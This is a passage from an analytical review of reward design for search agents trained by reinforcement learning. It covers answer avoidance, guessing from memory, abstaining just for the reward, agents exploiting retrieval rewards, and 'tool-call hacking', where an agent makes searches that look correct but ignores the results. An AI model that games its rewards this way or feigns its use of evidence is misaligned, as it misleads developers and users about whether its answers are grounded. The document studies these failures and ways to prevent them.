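Xu and colleagues argue that the policy learns the simpler behavior of not answering because it scores no worse than a wrong answer. This tie affects many questions. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, sampled 9,000 training questions from three datasets and found that the same copy of Wikipedia lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of them. When they trained an agent with Search-R1's method, it never answered 1,624 of those correctly. On such questions, an agent rewarded for exact match earns no more by answering than by not answering.

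But this only explains why the reward fails to prevent silence, not why silence would spread, because answering never earns less than staying silent under either reward. An agent with a 0.3 chance of being right expects at least 0.3 for answering and 0 for not answering. Xu and colleagues also describe the agent as minimizing risk, but a wrong answer carries no penalty, so there is no risk to avoid.

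The tie is also more common under exact match, because F1 gives partial credit to many wrong answers. If the tie caused the collapse, the exact-match run should have been at least as vulnerable, but it stayed stable with the same prompt.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found the pattern this argument predicts. They used GRPO to train an 0.8-billion-parameter model under three rewards, with three random seeds for each. The rewards were exact match, F1, and a version of F1 that gave 0.1 to a well-formed answer with no matching words. At the start, nearly three quarters of the rollouts produced no valid answer, mostly because they hit the 8,192-token limit. In the longest runs, F1 training cut that share to about 1%, while exact match left it at 37%. On test questions that need several steps, 22.8% of rollouts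 ended without an answer after exact-match training, compared with 12.7% after F1 and 5.0% after the modified F1.

The agents trained with plain F1 thus learned to finish, and their average accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 27.1% for the exact-match agents at the same stage of training. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that the trigger for the collapse Xu and colleagues saw is still unknown.

Results from other projects suggest the same thing. Wan and colleagues gave zero reward to rollouts without an answer and still trained a competitive 7-billion-parameter agent on F1. Their format reward broke the tie between a wrong answer and no answer by giving a small reward for finishing with a wrong one, but it made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues used F1 without a format reward in ZeroSearch and found that the responses were consistently well formed.

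Some of the runs in these comparisons may have been too short to show the problem. Wan and colleagues trained for at most 320 steps and Jayadas and colleagues for about 310, whereas the trouble in the F1 run by Xu and colleagues came after step 250. The first two groups also used GRPO instead of PPO for their F1 runs.

### Reward hacking or a degenerate policy

Answer avoidance is arguably a form of reward hacking, because the agent shifted towards behaviour that the reward failed to discourage, and changing the reward stopped it. A developer who wants to prevent such failures may not care whether the score rose or fell as the behaviour developed.

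Reward hacking raises the measured reward, but in this rerun the reward fell, because an agent that withholds its answer earns nothing under F1. The failure looks more like a policy that degenerated during training, with a reward too weak to correct it, than like reward hacking.

The steady accuracy on answered questions supports this second reading. The tie only removes the incentive to answer questions on which the agent would earn zero anyway. If the agent had stopped answering mainly those questions, its accuracy on the rest should have risen. It did not, so the agent was apparently dropping correct answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. This counts against the idea that the agent learned where silence would lose no reward, but it isn't conclusive, because a policy that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones could produce the same result.

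The one collapsed rollout that Xu and colleagues print comes from a different run, with exact match as the reward and a prompt that required written reasoning. The question is when the first Curious George book came out. The agent finds a passage that gives 1941, then repeats "1941" between reasoning tags without ever putting it between answer tags. Xu and colleagues present this as answer avoidance too, but the agent had an answer and failed to submit it. The gold answer was 1939, so submitting 1941 would have earned nothing. The example also shows that an agent can stop answering even when it isn't trained with an F1 reward.

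*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a similar breakdown in other tool-using models. It traces collapse in small models to growing confusion between the special tokens that mark tool calls and the ends of turns, although the models' underlying ability was largely intact. This kind of breakdown would produce what Xu and colleagues saw, with fewer answers that the program could score but similar accuracy among those it could.

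The cause can also lie in the training algorithm. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied Search-R1 agents trained with GRPO. Between steps 60 and 120 of one run, the policy assigned less and less probability to correct rollouts while the reward was still rising. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong rollouts retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout did. Penalizing the whole rollout therefore also makes a good first query less likely. The team added a term to the training objective that stops these declines in probability, and training became stable with the outcome reward unchanged.

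This mechanism may not apply directly to the F1 collapse, which happened under PPO, an algorithm Deng and colleagues describe as comparatively stable. Which algorithm is more stable also varies between projects. Xu and colleagues also found GRPO the least stable of three algorithms, but in *ReSeek* (2025), another search-agent project, PPO runs often collapsed while GRPO runs did not. Given this variation, a single collapse under F1 is weak evidence about F1 itself.

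### Penalties for skipping the search or the answer

Xu and colleagues repaired the reward by subtracting 0.1 if the agent made no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

reward = F1 − 0.1 × (no search) − 0.1 × (no answer)

Each bracket counts as 1 if the agent skipped that step and 0 otherwise. This gives the following rewards:

| | Correct answer | Answer with no matching words | No answer |
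|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Did not search | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Giving no answer now earns 0.1 less than a completely wrong answer, so training favors answering even the questions that the policy always gets wrong. The penalty for not searching is much smaller than the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer from memory still earns 0.9, and a single query, useful or not, raises the reward to 1.

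The answer penalty depends only on whether the agent produced an answer. The agent can avoid it with a wild guess or, under the formula as written, by putting "I don't know" between answer tags. The penalty therefore encourages guessing. To encourage honest abstention, a reward would have to score "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer.

With the penalties, the training score no longer collapsed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing actions could in theory invite reward hacking, but they report only benefits. Since they introduced both penalties together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the answer penalty. The differences in final scores are also hard to interpret without repeated runs. On exact match, F1 with the penalties beat plain F1 by 3.8 points for the larger model and 3.3 for the smaller one, and the exact-match reward by 0.7 and 2.4. In the experiments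 by Jayadas and colleagues, changing only the random seed moved the average by 3.0 to 5.2 points, though on a much smaller model.

Earlier rewards had already separated a missing answer from a wrong one. *ReSearch* gave 0.1 to a well-formed rollout whose answer had no matching words, and 0 to a malformed one. *DeepResearcher* (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite as an example of reliance on F1, deducted a full point for incorrect format. Plain F1 was therefore less standard than it might seem. A later agent, *Long-MDR* (2026), rewards completion and penalizes reasoning turns that use up their token budget without a tool call or a correct answer.

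### Stacked reasoning tags

The Curious George rollout belongs to the second pattern that Xu and colleagues describe. Search-R1's original prompt tells the agent to reason between special tags every time it gets new information. Early in training, the agent wrote a few coherent sentences there, but later it wrote fragments. For example, when asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs, it wrote the team's name, the phrase "last playoff appearance" and the year 2007 in separate pairs of tags before searching. It then added an empty pair before giving the correct answer, 2017. After the collapse, it repeated tags without answering.

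The correlation of 0.43 between tags and reward in the ten steps before the collapse is only limited evidence that the policy was stacking tags for reward. Chance is an unlikely explanation because ten steps contain about 5,000 rollouts, but all of them come from the run-up to one collapse. The window may also have been longer, since the main text gives ten steps and the appendix a hundred. Over a hundred steps, tags and reward could correlate just because both were drifting in the same direction. Even at face value, the correlation means that the number of tags accounts for about 19% of the variation in reward.

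The prompt could produce such a link because it asks for reasoning after each set of search results. A rollout that completes a search will therefore tend to have more tags than one that breaks off early, and it is also more likely to end in a correct answer. Comparing rollouts for the same question at the same training step would remove some of these effects, but not this one. A more direct test would be to add tags in the middle of a rollout, let the agent continue, and check whether its answers improve.

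Xu and colleagues avoided this collapse by changing the prompt. Their Fast Thinking template drops the instruction to reason and tells the agent to search or answer directly. With this template, training with exact match stayed stable. This suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the collapse, but it doesn't show that the policy was stacking tags for reward. Shorter outputs also leave less room for loops, and each response was limited to 500 tokens. The F1 runs used the new template from the start but still collapsed.

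### How much the new reward contributed to Search-R1++

Xu and colleagues combined their changes in an agent called Search-R1++. It uses the new prompt, F1 with penalties, and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that works without PPO's second model. Their results allow the gain to be split into steps, measured here by average exact match in percent:

| Set-up | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, as rerun | 40.3 | 28.9 |
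| With the new prompt | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| With REINFORCE instead of PPO | 43.7 | 32.8 |
| With F1 and penalties instead of exact match (Search-R1++) | 44.2 | 33.1 |

The penalties made F1 usable, but once the prompt and the algorithm had changed, replacing exact match with the penalized F1 reward added only 0.5 and 0.3 points.

The total gain also depends on a weak baseline, because Xu and colleagues could not fully reproduce Search-R1's published results. The published 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.1%, only 1.1 points below Search-R1++. For the smaller model, Jin and colleagues had already reached 38.9%, well above Search-R1++'s 33.1%, by adding a format reward to exact match and training with PPO.

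## Answering from memory instead of searching

Even with the penalties that Xu and colleagues added, a correct answer without any search earned a reward of 0.9. Most outcome rewards give such an answer the full 1 because they depend only on the final answer. This is harmless if the agent remembers correctly and the developer only wants correct answers. It becomes a problem when the developer wants answers based on evidence, or when the agent guesses because admitting ignorance earns nothing.

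### How often memory earns the reward

Most of the standard training questions have answers in Wikipedia, which is also part of language models' pretraining data. Larger models memorize more of it. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model without retrieval answered 36.7% of 3,869 benchmark questions correctly by exact match, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%.

Zhao and colleagues found evidence that answers from memory also earn rewards during training. Of the 3,321 training questions without supporting documents in their copy of Wikipedia, an agent trained with Search-R1's method answered 1,697 correctly at least once. For 831 of these, every rollout was correct, so the policy learned nothing from them. The other 866 questions, almost a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong answers, so GRPO reinforced the correct rollouts, including search queries that could not have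 found the missing documents. Some of the correct answers may have come from other articles that mention the same fact, so the 866 may not all be cases of recall.

When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained the agents, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. A drop in rewarded guesses may explain only part of that gain, because the added documents also meant that searches could succeed on more questions.

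Jin and colleagues trained an agent with a search engine that returned random passages, and the agent soon stopped searching. It still averaged 24.1% on seven test sets, compared with 43.0% for the same model trained with a good search engine, so the agent could get more than half of that score from memory alone. The share was higher on TriviaQA (49.4% against 63.8%) and lower on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps (5.8% against 19.6%).

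Some developers therefore remove questions that a model can answer without searching. *DeepResearcher* did this so that its agent would not come to rely on memory. It dropped every question that the base model got right in any of ten attempts, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) used five attempts by a different model, and *Traverse* (2026) removes questions that models without tools can solve reliably.

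These filters let some guessable questions through. If the model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer, there is a 60% chance that it will fail ten times in a row and the question will stay in the training set. The model can then still guess correctly in an occasional training rollout. A filter that uses a different model may also miss answers the policy remembers.

### When guessing stops paying

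Giving no answer earned no reward in the rerun of Search-R1, and "I don't know" earns none under most outcome rewards. A guess therefore has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is a main reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong. They point out that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the search fails.

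A penalty for errors can make guessing worse than abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −*c* and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A developer who wants the agent to guess only when its confidence is above *t* can therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A reward for abstaining has a similar effect. If "I don't know" earns *a* and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing has the higher expected reward only when *p* is greater than *a*.

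| Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Expected reward for a guess with a 0.3 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| −1 | 0 | 50% | −0.4 |
| −3 | 0 | 75% | −1.8 |
| −9 | 0 | 90% | −6.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3, against 0.5 for abstaining |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.

Search agents seem to abstain less after training on correctness alone. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the ReSearch agent trained from it, and told both to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. On 80 questions, the original model abstained 15 times and the trained agent about 3 times. Correct answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to 36. The sample is small, and some of the drop in abstentions was an improvement because the trained agent had also become better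 at answering.

Another approach is to have the agent state its confidence and to score that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the reward for correctness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If the reward subtracts this score, a guess with a 0.3 chance of being right earns 0.09 on average when the agent states a confidence of 0.3, and −0.27 when it states 0.9. The agent can still guess, but overstating its confidence lowers its average reward.

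### Search failures under exact match

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined what agents do during a rollout when only the final answer counts. They trained 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO, using exact match as the reward, and looked for three failures on seven test sets:

- answering without any search
- sending the same query more than once
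- sending an invalid query, for example one with broken tags or no words

At least one of these failures occurred in 23.4% of the smaller agent's rollouts. The retrieved text contained the gold answer in 43.2% of those rollouts, compared with 64.5% of the others. For the larger agent, the figures were 37.4% and 67.9%.

These gaps don't show how much harm the failures did. A rollout without a search retrieves nothing, so it automatically counts as a retrieval failure. Hard questions may also cause both repeated queries and poor results. The gap in exact match was wider for the smaller agent, at 19.8% against 52.0%, but those two figures don't average to the 36.0% that Wang and colleagues report for the agent overall.

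The 23.4% total also combines reliance on memory with clumsy searching, and the prompt allowed the agent to answer directly if it needed no further knowledge. The comparison doesn't include the models before training, so it shows that these behaviors remained after training with the exact-match reward, but not that the training caused them.

Their remedy, called DeSA, trains searching first. In the first stage, a rollout earns 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise, so an agent that answers from memory without searching gets nothing. The second stage returns to exact match. The table shows the results for the smaller model, in percent:

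| | Rollouts with a search failure | Gold answer retrieved | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| DeSA after the first stage | 14.6 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| DeSA after both stages | 7.0 | 64.5 | 40.3 |

Average exact match, with each test set weighted equally, rose from 33.6% to 36.3% for the smaller model and from 39.6% to 41.8% for the larger one. Training the smaller model on both rewards at once gave 35.0%. Adding a penalty of 0.2 for search failures to the first stage gave 34.7%, less than the retrieval reward alone. These differences are no larger than those Jayadas and colleagues saw when they changed the random seed of a much smaller model. The fall in search failures is more convincing because it is larger.

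Agents can also exploit the retrieval reward. When the first stage ran past about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while the share of rollouts that retrieved the gold answer kept rising. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent had begun to exploit the reward at the expense of its answers, and they switched to the second stage just before the drop. The reward also doesn't prevent the agent from relying on memory. An agent that remembers "San Francisco, California" can put those words in its query and will probably retrieve a passage that contains them.

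Evidence on rewarding retrieval is mixed. In three of the five settings Zhao and colleagues tested, a plain outcome reward beat three methods that give credit for individual steps. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, had more success with a more precise signal. They built 14,000 training questions with the supporting passages marked for every step, and gave extra credit to the words of a query that retrieved a new supporting passage. Average F1 rose from 51.3% to 54.3%, but only to 52.6% when they added the same credit to the reward for the whole rollout. On questions with marked evidence, the trained agent found more of the evidence but was no better at turning it into answers. The method increases the reward for good searches, but a remembered answer still earns the full outcome reward.

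### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

An agent that searches may still depend on memory if it recalls an answer first and uses the search engine only to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tried to distinguish this from finding an answer by searching, starting with BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that need long web searches.

In the first test, the agents had no tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The second test used a fixed collection of documents with everything that supported the right answer removed. Six agents, which had averaged 26.1% without tools, averaged 6.2% in this test. In the third test, the researchers traced the key information in each query to its source. More than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the agent's reasoning, not in a search result.

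*LiveBrowseComp* interprets these results as a habit of guessing first and then checking. The query test fits that reading, though a good researcher also forms hypotheses and looks them up. The result with the evidence removed is harder to interpret. The agents gave up or replaced many answers they could have recalled, perhaps because the remaining documents included misleading ones that looked like real evidence. An agent that trusted its memory would have kept its answer and scored about the same as before. So the agents depended on the search results for confirmation, even when their first idea was right.

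The researchers then built a new benchmark of 335 questions that nobody could answer from older knowledge. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before they wrote the questions, such as a software vulnerability or a sports result. Without tools, every agent scored below 2%. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The table gives the agents' average scores with search tools, in percent:

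| Agent | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
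| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The average drop is 28.6 points. Memory probably accounts for much of it, since the agents lost an advantage that the human searchers mostly never had. But memory doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, because MiniMax M2.5 answered about twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as GLM 5.1 did, yet its score fell slightly less. New and obscure pages may also be harder for these agents to find or read.

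The benchmark doesn't compare finished agents with their earlier versions or with agents trained on other rewards, so it can't show that the reward caused the habit. A model that has memorized many facts might guess first and check later even without reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding an agent for abstaining

Several of the A²Search researchers went on to develop a reward for abstaining that depends on what the agent can already do. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call the method AWA-RL. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent answers each training question correctly, which gives a success rate *p*. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention starts from this reward:

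abstention reward = 1 − *p*^γ

Success rates below 0.05 count as 0.05. The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it reduces the reward for abstaining. At γ = 0.2, that reward is 0.45 on a question with a success rate of 0.05 or less, 0.21 at a rate of 0.3, and 0.02 at 0.9. If the agent's chance of success in a given rollout equals its usual rate, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when that rate is above about 0.25. But the chance also depends on what the search finds. On a question with a success rate of 0.3, a rollout whose searches have all failed may have only a 0.05 chance of success, and abstaining then has the higher expected reward.

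A second part of the formula adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. If the agent abstains more often than expected from the success rates, the reward falls, to as low as −1. If the agent abstains too rarely, the reward rises towards 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned from 5,000 worked examples of searching. The table shows average results on three datasets of multi-step questions, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the other two columns:

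| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |

With γ = 0.2, wrong answers fell by 15.7 points and correct answers by 2.3, so the agent avoided about seven errors for every correct answer it lost. A fixed reward of 0.2 left almost the same share of wrong answers but reduced accuracy by 6.4 points. The advantage over a fixed reward appears smaller when the agent abstains more often, based on the rows for a fixed reward of 0.4 and γ = 0.5.

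Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce fabricated answers, but they count all wrong answers, some of which must be misreadings of a passage rather than fabrications. The abstention reward also doesn't penalize correct guesses, since a correct answer that the agent happens to remember still earns 1.

### Abstaining just for the reward

Agents can also exploit a reward for abstaining. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the worked examples and gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. By the earlier arithmetic, a reward of 0.05 should discourage only guesses with less than a 5% chance of being right.

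This probably happens because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. If one rollout in a group of 16 abstains and the other 15 give wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of 3.9, the same as a single correct answer would have received in its place. An untrained agent fails many questions in every rollout, and as it abstains more often, correct answers become rarer and even more groups contain none. Worked examples make this less likely because the agent starts with more correct answers, which get a higher advantage than abstentions in the same group.

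Unlike the answer avoidance in the Search-R1 rerun, this behaviour clearly fits the definition of reward hacking, because the agent gets more reward by abstaining even as it becomes useless.

Liu and colleagues saw a milder version in a 3-billion-parameter agent. With a fixed reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", it abstained on 53.1% of questions and its accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 45.1% for an agent trained on correctness alone. They then gave the reward only when no rollout in the group had found the right answer. Abstention fell to 35.2% and accuracy rose to 37.8%, still below 45.1%. However, if the agent stops trying under this condition, no rollout finds the answer and every abstention is rewarded.

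The full method, BAPO, adds two restrictions. Early in training, it rewards abstaining only if the share of abstentions drops below 5%, so that the agent learns to search first. Later, it withholds this reward on questions where the rollouts still produce many different answers, because this suggests the agent is still exploring. With both restrictions, the agent abstained on 16.8% of questions and its accuracy recovered to 44.8%.

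About a quarter of the remaining abstentions still look premature. Liu and colleagues gave the same questions to an agent trained without the abstention reward and allowed it five attempts at each. It solved 23% to 25% of them at least once, depending on model size. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the true share of premature abstentions could be lower.

### When answering from memory is reward hacking

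Searching takes time and money, and it doesn't always improve the answer. An agent that knows the capital of France gains nothing from looking it up, and the *LiveBrowseComp* test with the evidence removed shows that bad documents can lead an agent away from an answer it knew. The agent that Jin and colleagues trained on random passages was right to stop searching, because its search engine was useless. If the reward is meant to measure only whether the answer is correct, an agent that answers from a reliable memory is doing what was intended.

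If the developer wants an answer that the reader can check, an answer from memory earns the reward without meeting the goal, even if it is right. A penalty for not searching doesn't solve this, because the agent can run a search and ignore the results.

Even where only correctness matters, answering from memory is efficient only if the agent can tell what it knows. A developer can check this by making the agent search on questions it had answered without searching, and seeing whether its accuracy improves. If it does, the agent was skipping searches that it needed. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for rollouts without a search, so their results don't show whether their agent did this. To show that the reward caused the problem, a developer would also have to run the test on the model before training and find that it skipped needed searches less often.

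Standard training data makes it hard for an agent to learn this distinction. The gold answers and the 2018 copy of Wikipedia never change, so a fact the model remembers from that period stays correct throughout training. After release, the agent may get questions about a company's current chief executive or last week's election, where an answer that would have earned full reward in training is now out of date.

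## Searching without using the results: the Proof-of-Use study

An agent that has to search can still ignore the results. *DeepResearcher*, for example, gave a reward of −1 if a rollout was in the wrong format and otherwise used the answer's F1 score as the reward. An agent asked where the distributor of "Revenge" is based could search for the weather, format its tags correctly, answer "San Francisco, California" from memory and receive a reward of 1.

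In *PoU*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call searching without using the results "tool-call hacking". They designed a reward called Proof-of-Use to prevent it, and their agent was more accurate than a version of DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools. However, they did not measure how often the retrained DeepResearcher ignored its search results, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

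### The format rules of R1-Searcher

The developers of R1-Searcher had already run into cruder sham searches. Song and colleagues trained this agent in two stages. In the first, which used 350 questions, the agent earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct format, whatever it answered. The second stage dropped the search reward and scored the answer by F1, with 2 points off for incorrect format. The format rules were:

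- The reasoning and the answer must each be in their own tags, and the answer tags may contain only a short final answer.
- The output must not contain garbled or unreadable text.
- A search query must be in query tags, and the agent must not write "retrieved" documents itself without searching.

Song and colleagues refined these rules as new problems appeared. The ban on self-written documents addresses rollouts in which the agent skipped the query and filled the document tags with its own text. The ban on garbled text addresses the nonsense that a base model sometimes wrote late in training, in runs without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The limit on the answer tags discourages the padded answers seen under containment match. A Llama model trained without the first stage never searched, and including that stage fixed the problem.

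Song and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened. Their rules also check only the form of the text. In the first stage, one irrelevant query followed by a wrong answer could earn the full reward. In the second stage, an agent could ignore real search results without breaking a rule.

A reward for correct answers also does little to make an agent look for evidence. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) trained agents to search knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Without a reward for evidence, reinforcement learning raised the coverage of supporting facts by only 2.28 and 1.58 points on two benchmarks.

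### The two signs of tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as raising the reward with tool calls that look correct, without genuinely using the evidence they return. They describe two signs:

- The agent comes to rely on only a few of its tools.
- The agent's reasoning doesn't depend on the retrieved text, so its answer stays the same when someone changes that text.

The study's own agent has up to four tools: a web search, a browser that extracts relevant content from a web page, a search of a fixed document collection, and a knowledge-graph tool that returns short summaries. Every result has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must write "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the results were helpful, and list the identifiers of the ones it is using, before it continues reasoning.

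### How Proof-of-Use calculates the reward

The reward is the average of a citation score, a perturbation score and an answer score. If the rollout breaks the basic format, the whole reward is −1.

The citation score for a step is +1 if the tags are well formed, the cited identifiers exist, and the citations agree with the verdict (at least one identifier for "yes", none for "no"). Otherwise it is −1. The program averages these scores over all steps after the first, so four valid steps and one invalid step give (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. A rollout with no tool calls scores 0. The program doesn't check the cited text, so an agent that calls the first result helpful after every search gets the full score.

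The perturbation score tests whether the verdict depends on the text. The program picks one step with a valid citation, changes the retrieved text, and measures the new probability that the agent would write "yes". If the agent's verdict was "yes", unrelated snippets replace the cited text, and the score is the fall in that probability. If the verdict was "no", another language model writes a passage that looks relevant to the query but need not be true. This passage replaces one of the results, and the score is the rise in the probability. Some made-up examples:

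| Original verdict | Replacement text | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unrelated | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Yes | Unrelated | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| No | Relevant-looking | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No | Relevant-looking | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The test takes little compute because the program recalculates only the probability of the verdict. The program doesn't rerun the rest of the rollout, so the test can't show whether the final answer would have changed.

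The answer score combines two scores from a judge model. One measures how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and is 0 if the agent made no search or no valid citation. The other measures whether the answer agrees with the gold answer. The weight α shifts from support to correctness during training:

answer score = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(τ − *c*)))

Here *c* is a running average of correctness over recent batches, τ is the level of correctness at which both scores count equally, and κ sets how sharply the weighting changes. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, α is 0.95 when the agent gets 20% of questions right and 0.12 when it gets 70% right. Ma and colleagues chose this order because an untrained agent can learn little from correctness.

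Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rollouts that GPT-5 had written in the same format. They kept rollouts with three to ten steps in which every verdict and citation passed the checks.

### Accuracy against a retrained DeepResearcher

To compare the agents with equal tools, Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher with their own agent's tools and called it DeepResearcher+. They also tested a control trained on the GPT-5 rollouts but without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model accepted, out of 125 questions for Bamboogle and 512 for every other test set. The training questions for Proof-of-Use came only from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

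| Test set | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | GPT-5 rollouts only | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

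Proof-of-Use beat DeepResearcher+ on every set, by 7.2 points on average. The lead on Bamboogle is about five questions. On F1, the average lead is 4.6 points, and a Search-R1 agent beat Proof-of-Use on HotpotQA, 55.9 to 54.9.

The control shows that imitating GPT-5 was not enough. But DeepResearcher+ was not first trained on the GPT-5 rollouts, and no agent combined that initial training with an ordinary reward. The initial training may have made the later reinforcement learning more effective, as worked examples did for agents that learned to abstain. Proof-of-Use also trained on a judge's verdicts about correctness, whereas DeepResearcher's original reward was F1. Wan and colleagues got a substantially more accurate agent just by replacing F1 with a judge, so part of Proof-of-Use's lead may be unrelated to evidence.

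Comparisons between versions of Proof-of-Use avoid these problems. Removing the support score made training unstable and often led to collapse. Giving support and correctness fixed, equal weights slowed early learning and lowered the final level. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and the final score higher, which Ma and colleagues take as confirmation that the perturbation score works. However, averaging two tests also makes the score less noisy, and that alone could steady training. They plotted a run without the perturbation score, which is a more direct comparison, but didn't discuss the result.

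Another experiment used two sets of biomedical questions and a search tool for medical literature that the agents had not seen in training. Ma and colleagues then added an irrelevant tool. DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on BioASQ and from 42.1 to 37.6 on PQArefEval. Proof-of-Use's scores fell less, from 45.6 to 43.9 and from 48.7 to 48.3. Proof-of-Use was better at avoiding a useless tool, but it had also trained with more tools than DeepResearcher, and there are no figures for DeepResearcher+ with the irrelevant tool. The experiment doesn't test whether either agent used the results of its relevant searches.

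### Relying on one tool

DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, so it rarely opened the pages it found. Ma and colleagues measure how evenly an agent uses its tools by entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the tools, where *p* is each tool's share of the calls. If the remaining 2.2% of calls went to the knowledge graph, the entropy is about 0.36 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for equal use of the three tools. Proof-of-Use spread its calls more evenly and varied them between tasks. The entropies of the two agents diverged during training.

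Low entropy is only an indirect sign of hacking. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) points out that it may reflect appropriate specialization. Wikipedia can answer most of these questions, and a search snippet may be enough. An agent that uses only one tool can still read its results closely, while an agent that rotates through four tools can ignore all the results.

Poor exploration is another possible explanation. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), an agent without a reward for diversity quickly settled on a few tools and then stopped improving. A diversity reward kept its tool use varied and raised its final accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe a similar process in DeepResearcher+, where a tool that earns rewards early gets used more and the alternatives get used less. That process would make an agent inflexible, but it doesn't require the agent to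 ignore what it retrieves.

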